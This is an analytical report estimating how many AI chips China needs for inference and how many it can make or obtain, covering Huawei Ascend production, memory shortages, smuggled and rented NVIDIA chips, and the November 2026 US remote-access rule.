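DeepSeek's service used 278 machines at its busiest, 1.23 times the average. This ratio probably understates how much demand varies, because DeepSeek says it put all its machines on inference in the daytime. The peak may therefore reflect the size of the fleet rather than the number of machines users could have kept busy. At night, DeepSeek moved some machines to research and training and offered discounts to attract work that could wait. These measures use idle chips but do not reduce the 278 machines it needs in the afternoon.

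The country as a whole gains little from pooling. China has a single official time zone, so the afternoon peaks of different companies coincide. One company's spare chips also don't help another company unless their owner rents them out.

The best-known peak in China's AI use was surprisingly small. During the Spring Festival television gala in February 2026, Doubao processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance's Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). ByteDance supplied the figure during the programme, and the peak came when a host started a second round of audience interaction, as KrASIA reports in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza*. A full day at that pace would total 91 trillion tokens, which would take about 213,000 chips to serve at DeepSeek's rate.

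EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* puts Doubao's ordinary daily use at 63 trillion tokens in December 2025, and by early April it was more than 120 trillion. So the gala minute was at most about 1.4 times the average rate, and perhaps no higher than the average for February. The gala figure may cover only part of Doubao's traffic, or business customers and agents may use so many tokens that even a national television event barely raises the total. ByteDance could also have held back less urgent work that evening.

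### What could shift the estimate several-fold

The choice between the two national counts alone changes the number of chips needed by a factor of almost three, and the mix of tokens can change it more. Serving the narrow count takes about 0.14 million chips with 86% of input cached and an output share of 6.6%. Serving the broad count takes about 2.8 million with DeepSeek's mix, peak demand 1.5 times the average and at least 33 tokens a second for each user. The second estimate is 20 times the first, although none of the assumed values is extreme.

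Agents account for much of the growth in token use, so traffic in 2026 probably has more cached input and less output than DeepSeek's did in February 2025. Models and serving software have also improved since then. Both changes make 428 million tokens per chip per day look low for a well-run service today.

But DeepSeek is a skilled operator that ran two very similar models for a huge audience. A provider with many models has to keep chips ready for all of them, even those that few people use. Nixon and colleagues counted 9,174 models on their platform, many of which got little traffic. Such providers get far fewer tokens from each chip, and they serve a good part of China's demand.

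The number of chips also depends on their type. An H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H800 but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. If the H20 used the same fraction of its arithmetic speed in prefill and of its bandwidth in decode as the H800 does, DeepSeek's traffic would take about 3.3 times as many H20s as H800s. The multiple would probably be lower in practice, because the H20's slower arithmetic would lose less time to communication during prefill. The H20's disadvantage would be smaller still for agents that mostly reread cached text.

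The estimate alone can't show a chip shortage. Providers processed every token in the June counts, so there were enough chips to serve them at the speed and quality users got. The counts exclude requests that providers refused and tasks that companies never tried because the service was too slow or too expensive. A shortage would therefore lower both the counts and the estimate of chips needed.

The estimate shows how much of a given stock of chips inference would take up and how soon growth in demand would use up the rest. If the broad count kept doubling about every three months and output per chip stayed constant, the number of chips needed would rise from 1.2 million to nearly 5 million within half a year. At the narrow count's recent growth rate, it would rise from 0.4 million to about 0.6 million over the same period.

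## How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, these 2026 chips will have the arithmetic speed of about 0.9 million NVIDIA H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million. Chips from other Chinese designers probably add about a quarter to Huawei's total arithmetic speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now scarcer than processors, and about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled.

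### Designing around the controls

Export controls constrain China's AI chips mainly by limiting which factories can make them and which memory can go into them, and less by hindering their design. Huawei has therefore designed its Ascend chips around what its suppliers can deliver.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth | Main use |
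|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 400 at 16 bits | 64 | about 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | Training and inference |
| Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 128 | 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | Training and inference |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8 bits | 128 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.48 | Prefill and recommendation systems |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 144 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 1.19 | Decode and training |

The specifications of the 950 chips come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, and those of the 910C come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The table gives the 910B half the 910C's speeds because the 910C is two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The arithmetic conversion follows Epoch AI, which compares chips by their 8-bit speeds but uses the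 16-bit speed for the 910C because that chip has no built-in support for the 8-bit format.

The two 950 chips have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, which needs arithmetic more than memory bandwidth, so Huawei gives it cheaper, slower memory and saves the faster memory for the 950DT. Huawei calls the cheaper memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM.

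Comparisons with NVIDIA's chips can therefore mislead. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) is roughly right about arithmetic speed, but the 950PR has only 40% of the H20's memory bandwidth. A provider that replaced its H20s with 950PRs would process long documents much faster but generate answers much more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which is true of its memory capacity, but its memory bandwidth and 8-bit arithmetic speed are about half the H100's.

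Software is another weakness. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's programming tools, far less mature than NVIDIA's, and reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. The weakness matters less for inference. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that labs like DeepSeek still train largely on NVIDIA chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models.

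### Fabrication and yield

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The controls deny it extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which can print very fine patterns in a single exposure, so it uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, uses for NVIDIA's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade, and Xu also said mainland China would lag in process technology for a relatively long time.

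Huawei avoided much of this problem for a while by obtaining more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the controls, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, so new Ascends should now depend mostly on SMIC.

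How many chips SMIC can get from a wafer depends on yield, the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Huawei and SMIC don't publish yields for Ascend chips, so any calculation has to start from an assumption. Epoch AI's illustration supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. If defects fall at random, a die of area A (in square millimetres) then has this chance of working:

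yield = 0.70^(A ÷ 137)

The number of candidate dies on a round wafer 300 millimetres across is roughly:

candidates = 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of one die, and the second subtracts incomplete dies at the edge. Each finished 910C or 950 needs two working dies.

| Step | 910C (dies of about 665 mm²) | 950 (dies of about 400 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
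| Candidate dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Pairs | 7 | 25 |
| Finished chips if 80% survive packaging | 5.7 | 20 |
| H100s per wafer, by arithmetic | 4.6 | 10 |

With smaller dies, Huawei gets about 3.5 times as many chips and more than twice as much computing power from each wafer, although each 950 has less computing power than a 910C. Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield.

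The result depends heavily on the assumed yield for phone processors. If 50% of them worked, a wafer would give fewer than eight 950s, and at 85% it would give about 36. Manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, which raises the effective yield.

Even so, SMIC should be able to make enough dies. At 20 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month. Another 430,000 910Cs would take 6,300 a month if SMIC made all their dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it calls a conservative estimate. It puts the Ascend line's needs at no more than 20,000 a month. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same capacity, but Huawei is also building its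 own factories.

### Memory, the tightest limit

Chinese firms stocked up on HBM before the US restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI puts the stockpile at about 13 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimates that 11.4 million stacks came from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*.

The gap of 1.6 million stacks matters because most of the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei has used, and concludes that the rest could supply 280,000 910Cs in 2026. It then adds enough memory for another 150,000, which it thinks Huawei saved by using smuggled memory in 2025, for a total of 430,000. If the stockpile was only 11.4 million stacks, the first figure falls from 280,000 to about 150,000.

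China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, with much less from XMC. CXMT is the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2026, then to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies can supply enough HBM for only 240,000 950DTs in 2026, in a version with 96 gigabytes instead of 144.

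Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats each of SemiAnalysis's figures as the year-end rate and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They seem reasonable for a factory that is still expanding, but a small change in the schedule would move hundreds of thousands of chips from one year to the next.

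Sources also disagree about whether CXMT's memory is ready. Industry sources told ZDNet Korea that its HBM3 is still in testing and that mass production in 2026 is unlikely, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Futurum's consultancy report *Escape Velocity* describes CXMT as only one generation behind and already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which is more advanced than HBM3. The shortage of 950DTs late in the year fits a slow start better than it does Futurum's account. If the ZDNet Korea sources are right, even 240,000 may be too high.

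Epoch AI also includes 80,000 950DTs made with HBM smuggled in 2026. It infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the estimate highly speculative.

### Packaging and supernodes

Packaging joins the dies and the HBM on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring. The controls cover some tools for making vertical connections through stacked silicon, but not most bonding and alignment equipment. China also has large packaging companies with decades of experience, so packaging is a smaller obstacle than lithography or memory.

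Even so, each failed 910C package wastes two working dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. At the 80% success rate that Epoch AI assumes, every 100 attempts waste 160 stacks, so better packaging would save scarce memory as well as processors. Huawei's later chips need larger packages with more parts, which will be harder to assemble successfully.

The last step is to link many chips into a supernode, which works as one large machine. The controls hinder this step less because Huawei has long experience with telecoms networks. Its first large supernode connects up to 384 of its 910C chips. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these supernodes by September 2025, according to Xu, and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). With 384 chips each, 1,000 supernodes would hold well under half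 of the roughly one million 910Cs that Epoch AI's figures imply by the end of 2026. Most of the others are probably in smaller servers.

The Atlas 950 supernode, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026, can link 8,192 950DTs. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill 39 of them. Fast links across so many chips suit mixture-of-experts models, but distant chips in the Atlas 950 share links that can become congested, whereas every chip in NVIDIA's 72-chip system can communicate with the others at full speed. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how much congestion slows real work. A supernode also doesn't solve the memory shortage, because it makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, each of which needs memory.

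### Output in 2025 and 2026

Estimates for 2025 agree closely. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI puts the year's output at 800,000. Both rely on similar assumptions about stockpiled dies and memory, so their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would.

For 2026, Epoch AI adds up what each source of memory could support. The table converts its figures into H100-equivalents in both ways.

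| Chip | Memory | Units | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not standard HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 350,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 890,000 | 1,150,000 |

Epoch AI's own arithmetic total is 880,000, compared with 23 million for NVIDIA's output in 2026. The 950DT's share changes most between the two measures, from 18% of the arithmetic to a third of the bandwidth, so delays to it would reduce capacity for writing answers much more than for reading prompts.

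Half of the units in Epoch AI's total are 950PRs, and the 950PR count comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both reports rely on Huawei's own projections. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives more cautious forecasts from J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis of over a million chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon combined.

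Huawei's revenue gives another rough check. The $12 billion in Tom's Hardware's headline averages $8,000 a chip for 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, which would leave less than $5,000 each for the other 1.18 million chips. This seems low, so Huawei may have expected to sell fewer chips or to charge less than Epoch AI assumes.

If 1.5 million is about right, the year's output is large compared with current use. At DeepSeek's efficiency in February 2025, serving June's broad count of 500 trillion tokens a day would take the equivalent of about 0.49 million H100s for prefill and 0.68 million for decode. The 950PRs could supply the equivalent of 0.38 million for prefill, and the other Ascends 0.79 million for decode. If some 910Cs were moved to prefill, Huawei's 2026 chips could on paper handle almost all of the broad count and more than twice the narrow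 one.

Real capacity will be lower because weaker software keeps Ascend chips further from their peak speeds, some of the chips will go to training and research, and many were not yet finished in June. Still, China can produce a useful number of inference chips even though it makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA.

### Signs of scarcity

Buyers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can deliver. Before DeepSeek released its V4 model, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips, according to Liu's *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) reports that they were among the firms asking for more after the release in April 2026. Huawei has since raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were in short supply,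 according to The Straits Times. In September, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 output, and 88 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to serve its models in February 2025.

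快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants Huawei's 950DT chips for running models and doesn't currently plan to train on them. A shortage of high-end memory and other components limits this year's output to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei may need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order.

The export controls are only partly responsible for the memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce and expensive worldwide, and even NVIDIA is considering less memory for a future flagship chip as a result. But NVIDIA can buy from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, while Huawei cannot legally obtain their latest products.

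Reports that SMIC is at 98% of capacity are weaker evidence. A Maybank analyst gave that figure in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) and also described waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC's own figure for the third quarter was 97.3%, up from 93.7% the quarter before (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). Utilization was already 95.8% a year earlier (文, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, 2026).

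Those percentages cover the whole company, which mostly makes less advanced chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers a month is only about 12% of SMIC's total capacity, after adjusting for wafer size. The brokerage report *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) attributes the growing shortage to power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers, which go into AI systems alongside the main processors. SMIC's management expects wafers to stay scarce in 2027. A shortage of these supporting chips could delay servers, but it doesn't mean SMIC has run out of capacity for Ascend dies.

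### Other designers and the November 2026 rule

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power China makes, which would leave about 220,000 H100-equivalents for all other designers combined in 2026. These designers compete with Huawei for memory as well as customers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

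Estimates of market share are less consistent. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers together to win about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* reports a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei alone will have 50%. Both forecasts can be right only if the firms define the market differently or the other Chinese designers sell almost nothing.

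Unlike Huawei, some of these companies have been able to use foreign factories. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is mainly known for restricting remote access to chips, but it also makes it harder to use foreign factories. US rules already required foreign chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips if the designer did not have US approval. A factory could overcome the presumption in several ways, for example by showing that the chip was less powerful. The new rule narrows those options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

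Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and MetaX own no factories, so they depend on outside manufacturers. Their shares fell after the announcement, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Biren said Chinese companies already make and package its chips. Iluvatar CoreX and another designer, Enflame, said production was on schedule and they were working with domestic suppliers.

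These statements are meant to reassure investors and leave out how much capacity the companies have secured. Designers that lose a foreign manufacturer will probably turn to SMIC, which has little spare capacity, and those that need HBM will compete for CXMT's supply. The rule could therefore reduce China's total output in the short term and take some capacity away from Huawei.

### Forecasts to 2030

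The low forecasts compare Huawei's output with NVIDIA's. McGuire expects Huawei's computing output to fall from about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, as NVIDIA grows faster. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's model projects production of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of NVIDIA's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of NVIDIA's output.

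Epoch AI's model leaves out chips with cheaper memory like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign of another such chip in Huawei's plans through 2029. Huawei has since announced a 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, Huawei's total output could be well above the 1 million that the model gives for 2028.

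Epoch AI also made a rough, optimistic estimate for 2030, assuming that China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. Most of the increase over the 2028 estimate comes from more memory and faster chips, neither of which Chinese firms have yet delivered at that scale.

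Bernstein's forecast is much more optimistic, with China's supply possibly exceeding domestic demand by 2028. Futurum expects China to overcome its dependence on foreign memory in 2027 or 2028. These forecasts conflict only partly with Epoch AI's, because China could meet its own demand while producing a small fraction of NVIDIA's output. The forecasters disagree partly about how quickly CXMT can make good HBM and partly about how much computing power China will want.

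Whether China can make enough chips for inference could depend on how fast demand grows. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the recent rate in the narrow token count, it will reach the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s by mid-2028, assuming DeepSeek's 2025 efficiency. On paper, the chips in Epoch AI's domestic-memory forecast for 2028 could meet about two thirds of that demand, and chips from earlier years would cover much of the rest. If demand instead grows almost 16-fold a year, as in the broad count, it will reach about 300 million H100s, and even the optimistic forecast of 2030 output would cover only a small part of it.

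## How much foreign computing power can Chinese firms still use?

Chinese firms can still use a lot of foreign computing power, but by early December 2026 very little new supply was arriving. The two largest sources are NVIDIA chips that reached China despite the export controls and chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Another 600,000 NVIDIA H200s are in Hong Kong because Beijing has not let them onto the mainland.

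| Source | Number of chips | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth | Outlook in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s shipped in 2024 | over 1 million | 0.15 million | 1.2 million | New exports need a US licence |
| H200s on the mainland | tens of thousands | tens of thousands | | Beijing admits them case by case |
| H200s in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 0.6 million | 0.86 million | Beijing has not approved bulk imports |
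| Restricted chips in China | | 0.29–1.6 million (end of 2025) | | The US is tightening enforcement |
| Chips rented abroad | | about 1 million (end of 2026) | | Large providers need a US licence |

### NVIDIA chips that China can buy legally

More than a million H20s went to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of an interview with an Institute for Progress researcher. The figure is secondhand but consistent with the 1.3 million more that Chinese firms tried to order in early 2025. A million H20s have about as much memory bandwidth as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

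Serving DeepSeek's traffic would take about 3.3 times as many H20s as H800s, by the rough conversion used earlier. A million H20s could then process about 130 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's February 2025 efficiency, or three quarters of the narrow national count for June 2026. H20s are probably still an important part of China's inference capacity, but the stock has hardly grown since the US began requiring a licence to export them in April 2025.

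The H200 could have replaced the H20 as the main import. By May 2026 the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each firm's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips. If that applies to all ten, their combined limit is about a million chips, which matches the estimated cap on H200 sales under the January rule.

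The Chinese government has let in far fewer H200s than US controls allow. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 in the months before November. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. China's import policy therefore limits the use of H200s for inference more than US controls do.

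Most of each firm's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. According to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, Hong Kong can't power the chips that must stay there. This is plausible because an H200 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 600,000 would need about 840 megawatts.

If the same chips were on the mainland, they would add two thirds as much arithmetic speed as Huawei's entire 2026 output. At DeepSeek's rate, they could process more than 250 trillion tokens a day, about half of the broad count for June. Beijing could therefore relieve a shortage of inference chips fairly quickly if it changed its mind, but only once, because NVIDIA has stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some US licences, as Kok and colleagues report.

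ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker NVIDIA product that complies with the export rules. The list price of the order exceeds $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. If each card had about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H20, 3 million would equal roughly 450,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. But the cards may not all be delivered, since the Chinese government has already held back H200s that the US allowed.

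Chinese chipmakers would find it hard to replace all the foreign computing power that Chinese firms use. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that NVIDIA had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

### Restricted chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that restricted chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total computing power. Epoch AI could document nearly 300,000 from indictments and investigative reporting, which is close to the low end. The rest of the median estimate allows for undetected cases, so it depends heavily on judgement.

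SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, or the equivalent of more if many of the chips were newer and more efficient. China has room for them, since 1.5 gigawatts would take up about 6% of its data-centre capacity, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at over 24 gigawatts.

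SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped to, so a Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure.

The gap alone proves little, since legal goods that pass through a third country produce the same mismatch. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the controls don't cover. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. In the trade data for Indonesia and Malaysia, the average value per server is $350,000 to $450,000, and it rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so a large share of these machines must contain AI chips.

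That argument is good evidence of AI servers but weaker evidence of restricted ones. China also imported some H200s legally in 2026, and an average price doesn't distinguish these from chips shipped without a required licence.

The public data also cover only a fraction of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 gigawatts. Trade from earlier years would add to this, but most of the estimate must come from private supply-chain data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

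*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) finds a smaller flow in a separate check of trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same price per server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 chips. Servers shipped from Malaysia to China through another country could explain part of the gap.

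Taken together, the evidence makes several hundred thousand H100-equivalents likely. A million or more is plausible, though outsiders can't check it.

Prices suggest that this supply falls well short of demand. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. Servers with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which the controls bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Firms paying this much probably reserve the chips for training or their most valuable customers.

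### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese firm that could not buy an H100 could legally rent thousands of them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

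Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the US announced its new rule, the Institute for Progress projected about 1 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, puts the institute's totals for all sources at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. By these figures, rented capacity would make up 22% of the total in 2026 and 32% in 2027.

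Other estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's own computing power, which would make rented chips at least 38% of the combined total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from all sources at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The institute's 4.6 million is near the top of that range.

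Renting accounts for a larger share of projected growth than of the current stock. In the Institute for Progress projection, it provides 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms would gain in 2027. If rented capacity stayed at 1 million and nothing else changed, total capacity would grow by 52% instead of 91%. If rented capacity disappeared, the total would still grow by about 30%, to 6 million.

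Chinese firms expected restrictions on their remote access to foreign computing power. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping legal overseas rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. By November 12, firms were rushing to reserve NVIDIA capacity abroad, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026).

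### Why domestic inference mostly stays in China

There is little public evidence on how Chinese firms use rented chips, but much of it concerns building models. The US review followed the release of a new model, and when Tencent discussed the rule with investors, it talked about delays to its next model. Chinese companies with users abroad also need computing power near those users. Firms probably use rented chips much less to serve users in China.

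Data law is the main obstacle to serving Chinese users from data centers abroad. China's Personal Information Protection Law restricts transfers of personal data out of the country. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment if it sends abroad the data of more than a million people in a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would pass that limit almost immediately, and users' questions often contain sensitive information. Training is easier to move abroad because a company can send a prepared dataset once.

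Serving users in China from data centres in Malaysia would add little delay. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre industry. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip, and real networks might take twice as long. DeepSeek's users received a new token about every 50 milliseconds in early 2025, so the delay would be about as long as one or two tokens took to arrive. Users would wait for it only once, before the first word, because the rest of the answer arrives as a continuous stream.

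The delay matters more for spoken conversation and for agents. If an agent running in Malaysia takes 50 steps and queries a database in Beijing at each one, a delay of 90 milliseconds adds 4.5 seconds to the job. A firm short of chips would probably accept that if the law allowed it.

Renting foreign computing power helps domestic inference mainly by keeping other work off domestic chips. By the Institute for Progress's figures, Chinese firms have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents apart from rented capacity. Moving all the rented work onto that capacity would use 28% of it, and training teams would compete with chatbot services for the same machines.

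### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Its main change is a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The requirement applies to data centres in any country to which a supplier exports or transfers the chips.

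The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million. With 15,832 for each H100, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold of 758 chips is about 95 servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek's service used an average of 1,814 H800s in February 2025, 2.4 times as many. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 758 chips could process about 324 billion tokens a day, less than 0.2% of what ByteDance's Doubao models handled in June 2026. The threshold is high enough for a start-up to run a modest service, but too low for a large company's service.

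The threshold applies across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster, so providers can't avoid it by splitting chips between buildings. Linked sites are those that share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. A change of use also triggers the licence requirement, for example when an operator buys chips for a Japanese customer and later rents them to a Chinese one.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The penalty in that clause is the loss of future chips, so an operator that doesn't plan to expand might be tempted to continue unlicensed. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

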